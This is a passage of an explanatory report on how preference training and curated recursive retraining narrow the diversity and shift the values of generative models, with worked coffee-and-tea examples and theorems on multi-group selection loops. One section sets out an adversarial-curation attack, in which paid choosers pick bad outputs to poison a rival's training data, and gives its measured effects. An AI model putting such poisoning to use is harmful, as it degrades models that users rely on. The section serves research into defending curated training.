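According to the formula, a higher $\beta$ should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point, but when Kirk and colleagues raised $\beta$, variety fell further. They did not explain why. The optimum is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular training run will affect variety.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) repeated this kind of test on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Reddit posts and then tested on summarising news articles. In the table, higher scores mean more variety in meaning. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO, or direct preference optimization, is designed to reach the same optimum but trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

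| Data for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only | Then PPO | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| News articles | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Pseudolabels | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Preference training halves the variety in the first row and has no effect in the second. The lowest scores come from pseudolabelling, which uses a model's own outputs as the training answers, and there PPO raises variety. The last row matters most for a recursive training loop because it suggests that imitating synthetic answers can reduce variety more than preference training does.

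Supervised fine-tuning can also account for much of the loss. Zhang and colleagues measured variety at successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented 70-billion-parameter model, by having it continue poems. On a scale where 100 percent is the most varied, the base model scored 45.4 percent. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 20.8 percent, and preference training with DPO then lowered it to 10.8 percent. Each stage roughly halved the score, so supervised fine-tuning, which came first, caused the larger absolute drop.

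Fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models start with more variety than the people or texts they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too much variety or too little. The effect depends on the model and the data.

The full training sequence can severely narrow a model's answers on simple choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts that called for an even choice among several options. More than 94 percent of the calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the odds in favour of one option exceeded a million to one. Bringing such odds back to 60–40 would take a temperature of about 35, far above what commercial services allow. The paper attributes the problem to post-training and, as its title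 indicates, the models could still describe the distribution they failed to produce.

### How similar are current models' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of repetition in answers to everyday requests. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for stories, mottos and product descriptions. They had each model answer 100 of these queries 50 times each at the standard temperature of 1, and scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, on a scale where 1 means practically identical.

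Within a single model, the average similarity of the 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river.

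The study does not establish that preference training caused this. Jiang and colleagues list shared pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes. They do provide evidence for one way preference training could contribute. They had 25 people judge each of several hundred answers and pairs of answers, then compared these judgements with the scores of leading reward models. The reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed with each other. If a reward model mistakenly scores one of two equally popular answers 0.41 higher than the other, RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ can turn an even split between them into 98 to 2.

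A September 2026 re-examination supports the measurement but weakens its interpretation. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original. But a score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues' reference level of 0.1 to 0.2 came from answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they score higher even when their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief typically score about 0.7.

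Between 20 and 32 percent of such different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61 percent of all pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So even after the stricter comparison, ideas still repeat two to three times as often as a shared prompt would explain.

Counting ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. Of the 750 metaphors that the newer models wrote about time, 80.5 percent involved a river, though time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. It is not known whether people would be more varied. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that uses it this often might be imitating people accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

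### When less variety is not a loss

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measured variety only among valid outputs on programming and writing tasks. By this measure, fine-tuned or preference-trained models were more varied than base models, and reinforcement learning produced more variety than supervised fine-tuning.

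Suppose, for example, that a base model writes 100 programs, of which 30 work and use 20 different approaches. After preference training, 90 of 100 work and use 40 approaches. A user now has twice as many working approaches to choose from, even though duplicates have risen from a third of the working programs to more than half. In the paper, preference-trained models likewise had more duplicates among their good outputs, but they produced enough additional good outputs to make up for them.

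Removing errors cannot explain a loss of variety on the drink question, where coffee and tea are both valid answers.

A model may also express variety within each answer rather than across answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two goals. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a given population. Under Overton pluralism, a single answer covers all the reasonable responses, such as "Most people like coffee, but many prefer tea." A model that gave this answer every time would look completely repetitive on a similarity measure, even though each answer included both preferences.

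*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) notes that aligned models give longer answers and hypothesizes that they lose only low-quality information. The metaphors about time offer a partial test on recent models. Of the 750 answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and most of the rarer comparisons appeared only in those lists. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85 percent. Some variety had moved into longer answers, but only five of the 15 models produced most of the lists.

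Such answers would help a successor by keeping tea in its training data, but they would not show how many people prefer tea unless they included the proportions. A user who asks for just one suggestion would probably still get coffee.

### Which stage sets a model's values

A model's opinions and the variety of its wording can change independently. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked opinions. They assembled 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", on 11 topics and put them to four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families at many points during training. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing, and its labels matched those of human checkers on 92 percent of a sample.

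Supervised fine-tuning had the largest and fastest effect. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, its share of neutral answers barely changed, but it became 15 points more supportive. These shifts matched the training data, since about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

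Earlier models wrote the answers in both datasets. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the fine-tuning data passed on an earlier model's stance.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular datasets changed the models' stances much less. They attribute this to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style and length and rarely in the position they take. If supporting and opposing answers earn the same reward, their relative odds at the RLHF optimum are the same as before training. Some of the changes were larger than the paper's word "minimal" suggests. On climate change, PPO raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points, and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, raised it by 27.

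To test their explanation, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with two answers that took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO increased support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO left it unchanged, and a lower $\beta$ allowed somewhat larger shifts. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way, because the model had started with a low share of opposing answers. The same comparisons can therefore leave a model's values almost unchanged or change them substantially, depending on the algorithm and on what the model had already learned.

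## What happens when people choose which outputs the next model learns from?

Ferbach and colleagues prove that training a model to imitate examples can have the same effect as RLHF when people choose the examples. If each new model trains only on the outputs that people kept ($s = 1$), its outputs shift slightly further towards those people's preferences.

### One round of selection

In each round, the current model $p_t$ produces $K$ outputs independently. A person picks one by the Bradley-Terry rule, which means the probability of picking an output with reward $r$ is proportional to $e^{r}$. After many such picks, the next model trains on the picked outputs and learns their distribution exactly.

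How often will the next model give some output $x$? The first place in the pool contains $x$ with probability $p_t(x)$. Its chance of winning from there depends on the $K-1$ rivals, so we average that chance over the rivals the model might produce. The other places work the same way, so we multiply by $K$:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_2,\dots,x_K \sim p_t}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_2)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}\right]$$

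One round multiplies the probability of $x$ by $H(x)$, so outputs become more common when $H$ is above 1 and rarer when it is below 1.

Suppose the first model suggests coffee and tea equally often, and people shown one answer of each kind choose coffee 60 percent of the time. If people choose between random pairs of the model's answers, a coffee answer is paired with another coffee answer half the time and has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The other half of the time, it is paired with a tea answer and has a 60 percent chance. Its average chance is 55 percent, so $H = 2 \times 0.55 = 1.1$, and coffee's share rises from 50 to 55 percent.

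No output can win more than 100 percent of the time, so $H$ never exceeds $K$, and a small pool limits how fast any output can spread. With four pictures in a pool, a picture that starts as one in a million needs at least ten rounds to become the majority, however strongly people prefer it.

In a very large pool, the luck of the draw evens out. The sum in the denominator comes close to $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$, and $K$ cancels:

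$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

If tea has $e^{r} = 1$ and coffee has $e^{r} = 1.5$, an even split averages 1.25. One round multiplies coffee's share by $1.5/1.25 = 1.2$, raising it from 50 to 60 percent. The shift is twice as large as with pairs, because half of all pairs contain two identical answers, and choosing between those changes nothing. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error in the large-pool formula shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log K / K}$ for outputs near the top of the reward scale.

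### RLHF without a reward model

When the pools are large, each round multiplies the odds of coffee over tea by 1.5. The table shows coffee's share, in percent, starting from an even split.

| Rounds of selection | Pairs ($K = 2$) | Pools of four ($K = 4$) | Very large pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 65 | 69 |
| 5 | 74 | 82 | 88 |
| 10 | 89 | 96 | 98 |

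The general formula after $t$ rounds with large pools is

$$p_t(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

The best policy under RLHF is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. This is the same as the distribution after $t$ rounds of selection if RLHF starts from the first model and $\beta = 1/t$. One, two and ten rounds of selection therefore give the same shares, 60, 69 and 98 percent, as RLHF with $\beta$ at 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Kirk and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in their summarisation experiments, which corresponds to 20 rounds.

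This result is surprising because each model only imitates the answers people chose, and nobody trains it on a reward. A developer who trains a model on popular AI pictures from the web is doing a weak form of preference training, perhaps without intending to.

The loop is less restrained than RLHF, which always penalizes departure from the same starting model. One round of large-pool selection is equivalent to RLHF with $\beta = 1$ and the previous generation as the starting model, so the pull towards the original model weakens every round.

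In practice, people choose from small pools of outputs, so the match is only approximate. Ten rounds of choosing between two outputs shift the model about as far as five rounds with very large pools. Ten rounds of choosing among four pictures, as Midjourney offers, shift it about as far as eight rounds with very large pools.

### Why the reward rises and then levels off

Write $w = e^{r}$ for an output's weight in the choice. With large pools, the average weight in the next generation is the average of $w^2$ divided by the average of $w$, which gives

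$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[w] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]}$$

In the drink example, the even split has an average weight of 1.25 and a variance of 0.0625. The formula predicts a rise of 0.05, to 1.30, which is the average weight of a 60–40 split.

If people like all of a model's outputs equally, their choices are random with respect to reward, and the next model is the same. Outputs that are far more popular than others quickly displace the rest. Biologists know the same equation as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, with reproductive success in place of $w$. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a short derivation for a population that reproduces in discrete generations.

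For pools of any size, Ferbach and colleagues prove a lower bound on the rise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward among the first model's possible outputs. The paper calls $\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]$ the expected reward, although it averages $e^{r}$ rather than $r$. The average of $r$ cannot fall either, because $H$ is larger for outputs with higher reward.

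The bound also explains why the variance must disappear. The average weight can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so its total rise over all rounds is limited. Each round's rise is at least a fixed multiple of that round's variance, so the variances have a finite sum and must shrink to zero. Practically all of the model's outputs then have the highest available reward.

### What is left in the end

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a model that produces only the first model's highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions to one another. Suppose a model suggests coffee 30 percent of the time, cocoa 10 percent and tea 60 percent, and people like coffee and cocoa equally but tea slightly less. In the limit, the model suggests coffee 75 percent of the time, cocoa 25 percent and tea never. The loop therefore eliminates variation in reward, but variety can survive among the outputs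 people like most.

The loop ends with only coffee whatever the size of the majority, but a smaller majority takes longer. With large pools and an even start, coffee passes 99 percent after 3 rounds if people prefer it by 90 to 10, after 12 rounds at 60 to 40, and after 115 rounds at 51 to 49.

A very small error in the reward can therefore change the final result completely. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that if some of the first model's outputs nearly tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can lead to a limit that shares no outputs with the original one. It also proves that the loop still converges if people's judgments vary randomly around a shared reward.

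This instability matters less when the loop runs for only a few rounds. If people prefer coffee by 51 to 49, ten rounds with large pools raise coffee's share of the outputs from 50 to 60 percent. If a faulty filter reverses that preference, the share falls to 40 percent instead. The difference is real, but much smaller than after many more rounds, when the share approaches 100 percent in the first case and 0 percent in the second.

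Models trained on earlier models' outputs inevitably lose diversity with or without human selection, but selection makes it nearly certain which answer takes over. Without selection, tea and coffee are equally likely to take over if they start out equally common. If people shown one of each choose coffee 60% of the time, and each model trains on only 100 winning answers, the chance that tea takes over falls below one in a million.

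Chance can still eliminate a rare output, even one that people prefer. Suppose coffee makes up 1 percent of the first model's answers, and people choose 100 winners from large pools. Coffee then disappears in about four in ten loops, usually within a few rounds, because it can be missing from a sample before selection has made it common. Under the theorem, which assumes unlimited samples, coffee always wins.

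### Drift, narrowing or both

For opinions, picture brightness and many other qualities that vary along a scale, the outcome depends on how the reward changes along that scale. Suppose a model's opinions form a bell curve from left to right, and people like one position best, with reward falling as the square of the distance from it. Suppose also that the preference is mild, so that people choose the favourite position over one a standard deviation away 62 percent of the time. With large pools, the variance after $t$ rounds is $1/(1+t)$ of the original, so 9 percent is left after ten rounds. Sampling error alone, with 100 samples per generation, would leave an average of 90 percent after ten rounds.

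If people's favourite position is already the model's average, the range narrows but the average doesn't drift. Otherwise, the average also moves towards their favourite, and after ten rounds it has covered ten elevenths of the distance.

Opinions can also drift without becoming less diverse. Suppose people tend to prefer the more right-wing of two opinions, and reward rises linearly the further right an opinion is. If they prefer an opinion one standard deviation further right by 60 to 40, each large-pool round moves the whole bell curve 0.41 standard deviations to the right and leaves its width unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the reward has no maximum. In practice the drift could not continue for long, because a model that only reproduces what it finds in a finite sample would soon run out of more extreme opinions.

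Even if the reward has a maximum, the loop may not converge to a final distribution in the theorem's sense, which is convergence in KL divergence. That requires the first model to give the highest-reward outputs a positive total probability. If outputs lie on a continuous scale with a single best point, that probability is zero, and the model keeps concentrating on a smaller and smaller region around that point.

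### Exact copying, fixed tastes and nothing new

The proofs assume that each new model reproduces the distribution of selected outputs perfectly. Real training introduces errors, and some of them reduce diversity, as selection does. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* tested a language model that trained repeatedly on its own answers. The model's entropy, which is zero when it always gives the same answer and grows as its probabilities spread out, fell by 60 percent over four rounds.

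Two common practices caused the loss of entropy. The model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability, and it trained on every answer twice. On average, it kept 80 percent of its entropy per round. Sampling from all tokens raised this to 86 percent, and training on each answer only once raised it to 94 percent. With both changes, entropy stayed flat. Ferbach and colleagues' formulas leave out the effects of these practices, so they may understate how fast a model loses diversity in real training.

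The proofs also assume that people's preferences stay the same in every round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier models of curated retraining treat preferences as fixed inputs, although people's tastes may change in response to what the models show them.

A third assumption is that no new content appears. As in RLHF, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so $r_*$ is the highest reward among the outputs the first model could produce. Real models produce outputs that were not in their training data, by recombining what they have learned or by copying it with errors, so the loop might produce outputs that people like better than any of the first model's.

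The average is no longer guaranteed to rise in that case. Harris adds mutation to the equation, so offspring can differ from their parents, and shows that average fitness can then fall because most changes to a successful design make it worse. A wide peak of fairly good designs can also beat a narrow peak of excellent ones. In Harris's example with a single trait, a peak about as narrow as a typical mutation sustains only 62 percent of its maximum growth, while a peak ten times as wide sustains 95 percent. The wide peak still wins if its maximum is 30 percent lower.

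Harris takes this result from biology, but the same logic should apply when one model imperfectly copies another. A joke that works only in one wording would lose out to a slightly weaker joke that is still funny when a model rephrases it.

### Airplanes and confident pictures

Ferbach and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. They trained a small diffusion model on points in eight clusters and gave the highest reward to points within a set distance of one cluster's centre. In each of five rounds, the model produced 10,000 points and pairwise comparisons selected 5,000. The points ended up in the favoured cluster, as the formula predicts, since a cluster that wins every pairwise comparison grows from 12.5 to 99 percent of the points in five rounds.

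They then trained an image generator on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 pictures, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the generator trained on only those. No people took part, and the reward that guided the choices came from a classifier, a separate network that estimates the probability of each class for a picture and identifies the right class 92 percent of the time.

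In one experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane. The average reward rose in every round, and the generator eventually produced almost nothing but airplanes. This preference was much stronger than 60–40. When the classifier was certain that one picture showed an airplane and the other did not, the simulated chooser picked the airplane more than 99 percent of the time. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of the effect but gives little indication of how fast a mild preference would change the generator's outputs.

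Falahati and colleagues repeated the set-up and measured the collapse. The entropy of the classes was 0.03, compared with 2.30 for ten equally common classes. An entropy of 0.03 is about what would result if one class made up 99.5 percent of the pictures. The pictures within each class had also become more alike, with a variance of 0.05, compared with 0.72 when selection alternated evenly between two preferred classes. The reward may also explain this, because it favours pictures that look unmistakably like airplanes over those that are merely recognisable.

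In another experiment, Ferbach and colleagues made the reward proportional to the classifier's confidence in its best guess. Although the reward did not specify a class, the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal, with similar results in three separate runs. This reward resembles the quality filters that developers apply to synthetic data, which are supposed to remove unclear examples without changing the subject matter.

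This happens because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The experiment multiplied confidence by 15, so a small difference was enough to skew the choices. If the classifier is 100 percent confident about one picture and 80 percent confident about another, the simulated chooser picks the first 95 percent of the time. Any class whose pictures tend to be clear therefore becomes more common in every round. A filter for well-written drink suggestions could favour coffee in the same way, if the model happened to write better about coffee.

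Precision, a common quality measure of how many generated pictures resemble real ones, went up, so someone who inspected the pictures one at a time would have seen an improvement. But the Fréchet inception distance, another common measure, which compares the whole collection of generated pictures with the real one, got much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute the worsening mostly to the unequal classes, and note that in the airplane experiment the distance stopped rising once the share of airplanes had peaked. When the researchers mixed in real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal.

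### When some choosers want the model to get worse

Anyone who can choose outputs can influence the next model, including people who deliberately choose bad ones. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) study a hypothetical company that pays people to select unpopular outputs on a rival's service, so that the rival's users like its later models less.

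They assume that most choosers follow the users' real reward and a minority follow a different one. The change in average reward then depends on the variance of the real reward, which pushes the average up as before, and on the covariance between the two rewards. If users also tend to like the outputs that the minority favours, the covariance is positive and the average keeps rising, so careless or eccentric choosers may do little harm. If the two rewards are opposed, the covariance is negative and the average may fluctuate or fall.

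In the drink example, suppose that one chooser in five is malicious and always picks tea, while the rest prefer coffee by 60 to 40. In a pair with one of each, coffee now wins $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48$ percent of the time. After ten rounds from an even start, coffee's share is 40 percent instead of 89, and if the loop continues, coffee disappears. With honest choosers split 60 to 40, the outcome reverses when more than one chooser in six is malicious. A larger honest majority is harder to overturn. If honest choosers preferred coffee by 90 to 10, more than four ninths of all choosers would have to be malicious.

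Wei and Zhang tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten classes, with airplanes first. In each round, a diffusion model produced 50,000 pictures, of which 25,000 were kept. With honest selection, the model drifted towards airplanes, which confirms Ferbach and colleagues' result with a different kind of generator and a weaker preference (73 to 27 between neighbouring classes). They then reversed the outcome of 20 percent of the comparisons. When they picked these at random, the model still produced a fair number of the favourite classes, though results varied a lot between runs. When they picked them to do the most damage, the model came to produce mainly the classes users liked least. A test with 100 classes gave similar results.

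The damage would be hard to notice early. Rewards ran from 1 to 10, so ten equally common classes would average 5.5. After one round, the average was 6.4 with honest selection and between 5.5 and 5.6 under the different kinds of manipulation. One round of manipulation roughly cancelled the gain from honest selection, and a clear decline appeared only after repeated rounds. The pictures did not look noticeably worse, so checking image quality would not have revealed the problem.

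Wei and Zhang warn that removing suspicious choices, an obvious defence, can also remove the honest choices of minorities, whose tastes look unusual by definition. Mixing in real photographs brought the class proportions closer to those in the real data but did not restore what users preferred.

Such an attack would probably be harder in practice than in the experiments. The simulated attacker knew how many of its choices would reach the training data, and could learn the users' preferences from its own customers, who shared them. The theory also assumes that every round of training finds the best possible fit. Still, the attacker only needs to be able to choose among the rival model's outputs, as any user can.

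## Whose preferences survive when several groups or models share the loop?

Ferbach and colleagues show that only the best-liked outputs survive if a single reward guides every choice. In practice, developers filter a model's outputs, users then share the ones they like, and these groups disagree with each other and among themselves. Outputs from other companies' models also enter the training data. Whether a minority's preferences survive depends heavily on how these choices combine.

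### The owner filters, then the public

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati and colleagues study a loop with two selectors. In each round, the model's owner picks outputs from pools by the Bradley-Terry rule and trains the next model on the winners. The public then picks from the new model's outputs in the same way, but with its own reward, and its picks join the dataset. Over time, nearly all the data becomes synthetic. Each side's favourites are the outputs it rewards most.

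If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those survive, as with a single selector.

If the owner's and the public's favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive. For example, if the owner likes coffee and cocoa equally and the public likes cocoa and tea equally, the loop ends with cocoa alone.

If the owner and the public have no favourites in common, then by the theorem only the owner's favourites survive, and among those, only the ones the public likes best. For example, if the owner likes coffee and cocoa best, while the public likes tea best, cocoa second and coffee least, the loop again ends with cocoa.

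Falahati and colleagues call the case of identical favourites a "consensus trap" and suggest that some disagreement may be necessary to keep a model's outputs varied. In their experiments, disagreement slowed the narrowing. But their theorem on overlapping favourites implies that disagreement leaves fewer answers at the end, because two filters in a row keep only the outputs that pass both, and the overlap can't contain more outputs than either side's favourites.

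### Does the owner really prevail?

The result for conflicting favourites is easy to test when pools are large. One round of selection then multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. If the owner's and the public's selections both feed into every round, the two factors multiply:

$$p_{t+1}(x) \;\propto\; p_t(x)\,e^{r_O(x)}\,e^{r_P(x)} = p_t(x)\,e^{r_O(x)+r_P(x)}$$

The loop therefore ends with the outputs that have the highest sum of rewards, and it makes no difference who selects first. Suppose the owner likes coffee best and the public likes tea best, with these weights $e^{r}$:

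| | Coffee | Cocoa | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's weight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Public's weight | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Product | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If the model starts with equal shares, cocoa makes up 40 percent of its answers after one round and 90 percent after ten. The loop ends with cocoa, which neither side likes best, whereas the theorem predicts coffee, the owner's only favourite. The same formula still supports the theorems for identical and overlapping favourites, because outputs that are best for both sides also have the highest sum.

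Whose preferences survive depends on whether the public's picks change what the owner chooses from next. In the paper's equations they don't. The public's picks join the dataset, but the equations treat the owner's next pool as a sample of the current model's outputs, so the public's reward never affects the model. The owner would then have complete control, and the public could not even decide among the owner's favourites. If the public's picks feed back in full, neither side has priority.

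The theorem's outcome, with the owner's taste first and the public's second, does arise if the owner selects much more strictly. If the owner gives coffee a weight of 1,000 and the other weights in the table stay the same, coffee wins whatever the order of selection, so the owner's power would come from strictness rather than from choosing first. A developer's filter that almost never lets certain answers through is this strict.

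Falahati and colleagues prove that neither side can gain by misrepresenting its preferences, but this result also fails if both selections feed back. If the public picks tea so consistently that its weight rises from 3 to 30, the products become 3, 4 and 30, and tea wins.

Their experiments do feed the public's picks back into the data. In one experiment, the outputs were points on a plane, and the owner and the public each preferred points inside their own circle. When the circles did not overlap, the points ended up in the owner's circle. Part of the owner's advantage comes from timing, because each model trains directly on the owner's picks, while the public's picks reach the next model only after the owner has filtered them again.

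In the other experiment, the owner and the public preferred different lengths for sentences generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The average length settled near four words. The public wanted five or six, but the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three or four in another. Four words would be a compromise in the first case and match the owner's preference in the second, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

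### Three conditions that conflict

Falahati and colleagues prove a further theorem about a loop in which the owner's and the public's favourites differ. It cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- Full coverage: the answers that only the owner likes best and the answers that only the public likes best both keep a share of the outputs that never fades to zero.
- Symmetric influence: the final model would be the same if the owner and the public swapped preferences.
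- Independence from the start: any two first models that can produce every possible output lead to the same final model.

When successive filters select from large pools, the result cannot both preserve each side's favourites and avoid depending on the first model. Both sides' favourites survive only if they tie for the highest sum of rewards. Tied answers keep their starting proportions, so the result depends on the first model. Without a tie, the result doesn't depend on the first model, but at least one side loses its favourites.

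A loop based on Bradley-Terry choices can meet all three conditions when each choice follows one side's preference alone, and Falahati and colleagues studied such a loop in their next paper. They therefore overstate the theorem when they present it as a limit on every loop based on Bradley-Terry choices.

### One preference per choice

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati and colleagues assume that two groups share the selection and that only one of them decides each choice. Group one decides with probability $q$, and group two decides otherwise. With large pools, the update is

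$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[\,q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right]$$

Successive filters multiply the two groups' weights, so an answer needs support from both, whereas here the weights add, so support from one group can be enough.

The separate denominators also protect rare answers, because each remaining copy of a group's favourite receives more choices as that favourite becomes rarer. Suppose group one makes 60 percent of the choices and always picks coffee, while group two makes the other 40 percent and always picks tea. If tea has fallen to 1 percent of the outputs, a pool of 1,000 still contains about ten tea answers. Group two's choices all go to those ten, so tea returns to 40 percent in one round.

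Real groups also give some support to each other's favourites. Falahati and colleagues call this leakage and measure it with the factors $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. If $\kappa_1 = 0.1$, group one gives tea at most a tenth of the weight it gives coffee, so when shown one of each, its members pick tea at most about 9 percent of the time.

The limits on coffee's final share follow in a few steps. If coffee has share $a$, then at least $a/(a+\kappa_1(1-a))$ of group one's choices go to coffee. Coffee's next share is at least $q$ times that, even if group two never picks coffee. Once the share has stopped changing,

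$$a \;\ge\; q\,\frac{a}{a+\kappa_1(1-a)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \;\ge\; \frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}$$

The same argument for tea gives an upper limit, so

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

With $q = 0.6$ and leakage of 0.1 each way, coffee's share settles between 56 percent ($0.5/0.9$) and 67 percent ($0.6/0.9$). If coffee and tea are the only possible answers, it settles at 62 percent from any starting shares that include both drinks.

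If each group makes half the choices, the share is exactly 50 percent. Both favourites survive, the groups could swap places without changing the result, and the starting shares don't matter. This loop meets all three conditions that are incompatible under the earlier theorem.

The University of Waterloo thesis *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* combines the two kinds of loop and concludes that the order in which different groups select is critical. The calculations in this report suggest that order matters less than whether the groups' choices are multiplied or added.

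### Small pools and good compromises

The protection for rare answers depends on pool size. The table shows coffee's final share, in percent, when group one makes 60 percent of the choices and each group always picks its own drink if the pool contains it.

| Pool size | Coffee's final share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 |
| 4 | 68 |
| Very large | 60 |

When tea is rare, a small pool seldom contains more than one tea answer. A lone tea answer wins whenever group two chooses, which is 40 percent of the time. The average answer in a pool of $K$ wins $1/K$ of the time. Tea can therefore recover only if $1/K$ is less than 40 percent, which requires a pool of at least three answers.

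When each choice is between two outputs, the minority's drink disappears completely. The results of pairwise choices depend only on the size of the majority, so a divided public has the same effect on the loop as one in which everyone mildly prefers coffee. The outcomes differ only with larger pools. Falahati and colleagues tested pools of 16 to 1,024 outputs and found that from 256 upwards, the results practically matched the large-pool theory.

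Their theorem also assumes that everything outside the two groups' favourites becomes rarer in every round, which excludes the case of a good compromise. Suppose each group makes half the choices, leakage is 0.1, and the model also suggests cocoa. If each group, shown cocoa and its own favourite, picks cocoa more than about 35 percent of the time, cocoa spreads until coffee and tea have both disappeared, because both groups sometimes choose it even though neither likes it best.

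Falahati and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the analysis should treat such a compromise as an additional favourite. They saw something similar in an experiment with points on a plane, where each group preferred points close to its own ideal. When the ideals were far apart, the model kept two clusters. When they were less than about two units apart, the clusters merged into one between them, so the loop preserved sharp disagreements better than mild ones.

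### The result as a bargain

Falahati and colleagues interpret the final shares as the solution to a bargaining problem. In the economist John Nash's theory, two parties who must agree on an outcome choose the one that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what that party would get without an agreement. Here, the worst case for each group is a model that produces only the other group's favourites. If group one's favourites have share $a$, then group one's gain is proportional to $a$ and group two's to $1-a$. Weighting the groups by how often they choose gives the product

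$$a^{q}\,(1-a)^{1-q}$$

The product is highest where $q/a = (1-q)/(1-a)$, so $a = q$. A group that makes 60 percent of the choices gets 60 percent of the outputs, the same share as in the loop without leakage.

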